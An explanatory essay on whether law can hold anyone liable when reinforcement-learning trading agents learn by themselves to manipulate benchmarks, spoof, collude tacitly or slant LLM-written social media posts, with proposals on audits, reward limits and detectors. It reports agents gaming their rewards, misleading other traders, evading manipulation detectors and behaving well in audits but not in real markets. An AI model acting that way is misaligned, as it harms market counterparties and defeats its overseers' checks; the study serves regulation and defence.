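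For some contracts, recklessness may be enough for liability. The CFTC rule used against Phillips forbids anyone to use a manipulative device "intentionally or recklessly" in connection with a swap, a broad class of derivatives that would include many benchmark contracts. A felony conviction also requires willfulness. In securities law, courts often accept recklessness as scienter for ordinary fraud, but Rauterberg describes the requirement for manipulation as intent.

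Even under the CFTC rule, if a real trade is manipulative only because of its purpose, it is not obvious how anyone could use one recklessly. A court would first have to decide whether the agent's trades were manipulative, perhaps by looking at what its reward led it to do, and then whether a person was reckless about that. Gorfine's answer therefore depends on something like Gervais and Nay's account of intent.

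A developer who wants to manipulate a benchmark and trains an agent to do it has the necessary intent, and the agent is just a tool. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, an article by the trade publication Risk.net, Wellman calls such "supercharged manipulation" likely, because people who already manipulate markets will use the latest tools. But their intent can be hard to prove. Phillips told a colleague and a banker in recorded messages that he was trying to push the rate through 12.50. A careful manipulator could include the benchmark contracts in an agent's reward, write down only that the goal is profit, and leave no such messages.

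Liability is less certain for a developer who foresees manipulation but doesn't want it. The judge at Phillips's trial told the jury that knowing his trades would affect the exchange rate was not enough to convict him; he had to have made them for that purpose. Under that standard, a developer who only predicts that an agent will move a benchmark might escape a criminal conviction. Recklessness fits this case much better, since the developer knew of the danger and went ahead.

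It is also getting harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the manipulation. Wellman told Van Hollen that benchmark manipulation is "pretty easy for an AI to figure out", and added that even a developer who did not want it would find it very hard to rule out. A prosecutor could cite the first remark to show that the manipulation was foreseeable, though a defence lawyer could cite the second to argue that it was hard to prevent. But a trading firm that rewards an agent for gains on benchmark contracts can now learn of the risk from published experiments, which the designers of 2019 did not have.

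A developer may also ignore warning signs. Suppose the firm's records show that an agent loses money on nearly every trade but makes it back whenever the benchmark settles. A manager who asks no questions is the person Gorfine had in mind, and courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as equivalent to knowledge. A manager who investigates, understands where the profit comes from and leaves the agent running is in a worse legal position, because a person has then chosen the strategy and a jury could infer that the manager has adopted its purpose.

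The CFTC can also penalise registered firms that fail to supervise their trading diligently, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone manipulated a price or intended to. But this punishes poor controls instead of manipulation, and the requirement doesn't cover firms that don't have to register.

The remaining case is the developer who could not have known that the agent would manipulate a benchmark. The clearest example may involve two firms. One sells a trading agent that learns from its owner's total profit, and the other buys it and connects it to all of its accounts. The seller doesn't know what contracts the buyer holds, the buyer doesn't know how the agent learns, and neither need be reckless. Existing manipulation law probably holds no one liable in this case, though the people on the other side of the benchmark contracts lose just as much. Wellman's instinct is that whoever deploys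 a tool should answer for what it does, as he told the committee when its chair asked about chatbots.

The draft is right that intent-based law has a gap, but the gap is smaller than "no person chose the strategy" suggests. It lets developers escape liability if they were honestly and reasonably ignorant, and in practice it also protects some who were not, because regulators may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

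Practising lawyers have started to advise clients on this basis. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an April New York Law Journal article by four of the firm's lawyers. The lawyers consider how regulators might apply the main securities fraud statute and the wire fraud statute to AI trading, and see proving intent as a central challenge when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. They recommend that firms document what users intend and regularly audit what their algorithms do.

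A document recording that the firm wanted only lawful profit helps its defence, but an audit may turn up evidence of manipulation, after which the firm can no longer claim ignorance. A firm worried only about liability might therefore prefer plenty of documentation and few audits, although a regulator could call that wilful blindness.

There appears to be no public enforcement case against the developer or user of a self-taught trading agent. The Ropes & Gray lawyers cite academic studies as evidence that agents can discover manipulation without human direction. Lawyers can still only predict how a court would apply any of these doctrines to such an agent.

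### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a similar gap. The Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who watch one another and independently decide not to compete hard have made no agreement, so they generally don't violate the Act, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several informed speculators learned by reinforcement. The agents earned more than competition would allow, without agreeing, communicating or intending to collude. Sometimes they learned a kind of threat, in which each agent traded cautiously to avoid revealing its information through the price, but traded aggressively for a while if the price suggested that another agent had stopped being cautious.

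In other conditions, the same profits came from a shared mistake. An agent that tried trading aggressively and happened to lose money would stop, so it never learned that aggressive trading was profitable on average. When all the agents made this mistake, they all traded cautiously and profited.

The shared mistake is a harder case than benchmark manipulation for a law based on intent. The benchmark agent's losing trades at least have an identifiable function. Agents that have all wrongly given up on competing are not pursuing collusion in any sense, so they would have no intent to collude even under a broad definition of machine intent. Each firm could also truthfully say that its own agent had merely learned to be cautious.

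## What Wellman and his co-authors would change

Wellman recommended very little when he testified before the Senate in September 2023. He asked whether current rules could handle an AI that learned to manipulate by itself, but he left the question open and did not propose a new legal definition of manipulation. He said that he and other researchers favoured frequent batch auctions, a different way of matching buyers with sellers. He told the senators that AI's effect on markets would largely depend on "how we reconsider market designs and governance mechanisms".

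The detailed proposals come from the 2021 draft that Wellman wrote with Barr, Rauterberg and Shearer. No published version appears to exist. In January 2025, Rauterberg named the other three as collaborators "with whom I have been studying" algorithmic traders, so the project may have continued. Any of the four may have changed their minds since 2021.

### From punishment to prevention

Barr and his co-authors want the law to rely less on severe punishment after the fact and more on prevention and on quicker, milder sanctions with a lower burden of proof. The present approach can be slow. Nearly eight years passed between Neil Phillips's trades and the ruling that upheld his conviction, and a trading firm could replace its agent many times in that period.

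A milder penalty can deter more than a severe one if it is much more likely. In the toy example, a manipulation earns 7,500. A firm that cares only about expected profit would go ahead if it faced a 2% chance of a 300,000 penalty, which costs it 6,000 on average, but not if it faced a 25% chance of a 40,000 penalty, which costs it 10,000 on average. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if a lower burden of proof does not make penalties much more likely.

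### Changing what counts as manipulation

Wellman and his co-authors would like the Supreme Court to rule that real trades can be manipulative, which would end the disagreement among the appeals courts. A firm could then no longer argue that buying at a price somebody freely offered is always lawful. But the government would still have to prove scienter, so the ruling alone would do little about the benchmark agent. A ruling is also less urgent now that the Second Circuit has upheld Phillips's conviction.

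Their proposal for a new definition of manipulation goes much further. It would describe the forbidden conduct, and a regulator would not have to prove intent or show that the conduct caused a price to change. The model is Rule 5210.03 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. The rule forbids brokers to engage in or facilitate two patterns of trading when they occur frequently:

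- A trader places several orders on one side of the market, supply or demand shifts, and the trader makes a trade on the other side and then cancels the original orders.
- A trader places an order that narrows the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and then trades against someone who has joined at the new price.

The benchmark agent would rarely have broken this rule. Traders in the simulated market have at most one order waiting at a time, so the agent could not have produced the pattern that requires several orders, and it could have produced the other only by accident. A benchmark rule would have to describe different behavior, perhaps a trader repeatedly buying at aggressive prices during the benchmark period while holding contracts that gain from a higher benchmark. The hand-written manipulator would probably fit that description, because its offset should make it buy more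 often than it sells.

It would then be unnecessary to determine the agent's intent, but someone would have to know about the benchmark contracts. These contracts don't appear in the exchange's order records and may fall under a different regulator.

Two existing laws come closer to such a rule than FINRA's does. Since 2010, US law has banned traders on futures exchanges from showing intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution during the closing period, although this test still depends on the trader's state of mind. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. It defines manipulative trades by their likely effect on prices, with a defence for trades that have a legitimate reason and follow accepted market practice.

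### Checking orders and limiting rewards

The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A broker-dealer that connects traders to an exchange must check their orders before they arrive, for example by rejecting obviously mistaken prices. Its surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The 2021 draft would have broker-dealers use this position to monitor for manipulation. They could block an order within moments, without waiting for complaints from other traders, who gain from the manipulator's bad trades.

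An ordinary price check would probably not have stopped the benchmark manipulator. The hand-written version shifted its prices by only about 2.5%, and a limit tight enough to stop that could also block honest orders on a volatile day. To catch it, the broker-dealer would have had to study the pattern of trades and compare it with contracts the trader might hold at another firm. Some trading firms are also their own broker-dealers, so they would be monitoring themselves.

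The most direct remedy is to limit when an agent's reward may include the firm's benchmark positions, because this would have removed the benchmark agent's incentive to manipulate. But a total ban would be awkward, because an agent meant to offset the risk of a firm's benchmark contracts has to take account of them.

A firm could also restore the incentive to manipulate without including the contracts in the reward. It could train twenty agents on trading profit alone, try each in the market, and keep the one for which the firm's overall results were best while it was trading. This would also select for manipulation, but more slowly. The limits would not have affected the spoofing agent in Byrd's 2022 experiment, which had no benchmark contracts.

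A regulator cannot enforce a limit on rewards without seeing how firms train their agents, which is one reason to combine the limit with the audits and licensing proposed in the draft. An auditor could apply the but-for test by retraining an agent without benchmark contracts, which would have exposed the benchmark agent. Licensing would allow the quick sanctions favoured in the draft, because a regulator could suspend a licence without proving a crime.

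However, an audit's reliability depends on how closely its simulated market matches the real one. An agent might behave well in the simulation but find an opportunity to manipulate the benchmark in the real market. An agent that keeps learning after the audit may also develop a strategy that the auditor never saw.

### Remedies for speed and fake orders

A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval, half a second in Wellman's example, rather than filling each one as it arrives. It then fills the compatible orders at a single price. Wellman recommended this to the Senate as a remedy for latency arbitrage, in which traders use an advantage of milliseconds or microseconds to profit from trades that would have happened anyway. Arriving first within a batch brings no benefit. A speed bump, which delays incoming orders by a fraction of a second, also makes tiny speed advantages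 less valuable.

Neither remedy has much to do with the benchmark agent, which acts about once every 200 time steps and gains nothing from being fast. Batch auctions could even make VWAP easier to move. Suppose ten units trade in total, five of them in one batch, and the manipulator's bid raises that batch's price by 200. The manipulator overpays by 200 on the one unit it buys, but all five units trade at the higher price, so VWAP rises by

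5 × 200 ÷ 10 = 100.

Overpaying by 200 on a single trade in a continuous market would have raised the benchmark by only 20. But a batch brings more competing orders together, which may make its price harder to move. The benchmark experiments used a continuous market, so they don't show which effect is larger.

The draft's tax on cancelled orders mainly addresses spoofing, which depends on cancellations, whereas the benchmark agent moves VWAP with completed trades. The agent also withdraws its unfilled orders, but so does every other trader in the simulation, so the tax would fall on all of them.

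Even against spoofing, the tax would work only if it were large enough. Byrd's agent paid a small cost for every request it sent to the exchange and learned to spoof anyway. A large tax would be expensive for market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell, because they cancel orders whenever they update their prices. Wellman told the Senate that algorithmic market making improves efficiency, particularly in markets with little trading, although it can take profits from investors in busier ones.

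### Honest trades that look the same

If regulators no longer have to prove intent, they may penalise legitimate hedging (trading to offset a risk) or simply large orders. Suppose a bank agrees to sell a customer €100 million at that afternoon's benchmark exchange rate. The bank gains from a higher benchmark because the customer will pay that rate. It also needs to obtain the euros, and the safest way is to buy them during the benchmark period, so that its costs match the price it will receive. Those purchases push the benchmark up. To an investigator, the bank would look just like a manipulator, because it bought heavily during the benchmark period while holding a contract that gains from a higher benchmark.

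Unlike the benchmark agent, the bank has to deliver the euros, so buying them reduces its risk. The agent's contracts pay only cash, and buying the security adds to what it stands to lose if prices fall. A rule could therefore exempt purchases that match an obligation to deliver. But a bank might buy only what it owes and still time its purchases to push the benchmark up, so the exemption would need further conditions, which would complicate the rule.

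Barr and his co-authors reply that nobody should face criminal liability without intent, and that civil sanctions under the new definition would be milder. Milder sanctions would do less harm to each honest trader penalised by mistake, but would not make such mistakes rarer. If banks expect to pay occasional penalties for honest hedging, they will probably charge customers more for trades at the benchmark rate. The authors acknowledge that they have not fully analysed the costs and benefits of their proposals. That analysis matters most for the definition without intent, whose value depends on how many manipulators it would catch for each honest trader it penalised.

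### Detectors and evaders

Regulators can use machine learning to look for manipulation, but Wellman warned the Senate that this leads to "a kind of AI arms race". Manipulators can use any improvement in detection to improve their evasion, and he considers the outcome in any particular case an open question. His group's studies give some reason for optimism, because evading detection also weakened the manipulation. Wellman said he could not be sure that this will always happen, but if it is generally true, a detector can reduce the harm even when it catches nobody.

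The same trade-off is plausible for benchmarks, because a manipulator that wants to look ordinary has to overpay less, or less often, and so moves VWAP less. But a low detector score may be weak evidence that an agent is harmless, since other traders still lost heavily to the low-scoring agents in Byrd's 2022 experiment.

### Manipulation through language

Wellman told the Senate that language models allow trading systems to use large bodies of text, question people for information, and spread misleading claims. He expects manipulators to use these models for pump-and-dump schemes, in which the owner of a share talks up its price and then sells.

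Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether an agent could learn something similar by itself. Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund through a simulated exchange and added two traders. One reads simulated social media posts and buys or sells about once a minute based on their sentiment. The other is a reinforcement learning agent, trained with an algorithm closely related to the benchmark agent's.

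The learning agent chooses two numbers. One sets how much to buy or sell. The other, between −1 and 1, sets the mood of a post in the other trader's feed. The program turns this second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passes it to a small language model, which writes the post. The agent's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. Nobody instructs the agent to mislead anyone, and it has no information about what either number means.

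Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could not post and 180 in which it could. The agent's average profit was 50% higher when it could post, at about $803 compared with $533, and it increased for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to slant its posts so that the other trader would move prices in the agent's favour.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 50% figure suggests. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 more on average, while the agent gained $270, so nearly all of the extra profit came from somewhere else, presumably from the replayed orders, which cannot react to a change in price. The results also varied enormously between trials. If the trials are independent, the spreads Byrd reports put the improvement at roughly 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Comparing the same securities on the same days might give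 a clearer answer. Byrd also suggests replacing the trader who reads the posts with one that learns, which might begin to ignore a manipulated feed.

A court might recognise a false post as a manipulative act more easily than a real trade made at a loss. One of the posts in Byrd's experiment refers to a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened. But the problem of intent would remain, and much of the 2021 draft would not help. A broker-dealer that checks orders does not see social media posts, and limits on benchmark contracts in the reward would not affect an agent that has no such contracts. An audit could find the behaviour, but only if the auditor's simulation included a social media feed.

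### What officials have said and done

Barr (2025) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech he gave to the Council on Foreign Relations that February, while he was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. He warned that profit-seeking agents "may converge on strategies to maximize returns through coordinated market manipulation", which he thought could fuel bubbles and crashes. His recommendations were much more general than the draft's. He said financial institutions should work out how to keep people involved in AI processes, and regulators may need to update their framework for managing model risk. He stressed that he was giving his own views, and he did not call for a manipulation rule that didn't require intent.

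At the Bank of England, the most persistent voice has been Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. His speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) considered trading agents built on neural networks. As Regulation Tomorrow (2024) summarises it, Hall warned that an unconstrained goal of maximising profit could lead to collusion or destabilising behaviour, and that an agent might learn the value of amplifying a shock. He also said that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

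In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

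The Bank has started to study such agents in simulations. In April 2026 it told lawmakers that its tests would focus on herding, in which many agents sell at once and worsen a fall in prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has since said that its "frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human is unlikely to be able to supervise everything they do.

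Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Financial Policy Committee's assessment that November. The committee found that critical financial functions still made limited use of autonomous agents, and said that liability and compensation for automated transactions that go wrong remained unresolved. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. Its method resembles that of Wellman's group, but the Bank is mainly concerned with financial stability.

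US rules on trading algorithms mostly concern people and exchanges. Since 2017, FINRA has required the people mainly responsible for designing algorithmic strategies for shares to register as securities traders. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that some automated trading firms register and keep their source code available for inspection. Many firms objected to exposing their trade secrets. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles requiring futures exchanges to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading. Neither FINRA's rule nor the CFTC's principles require a firm to disclose whether an agent's reward includes its benchmark contracts.
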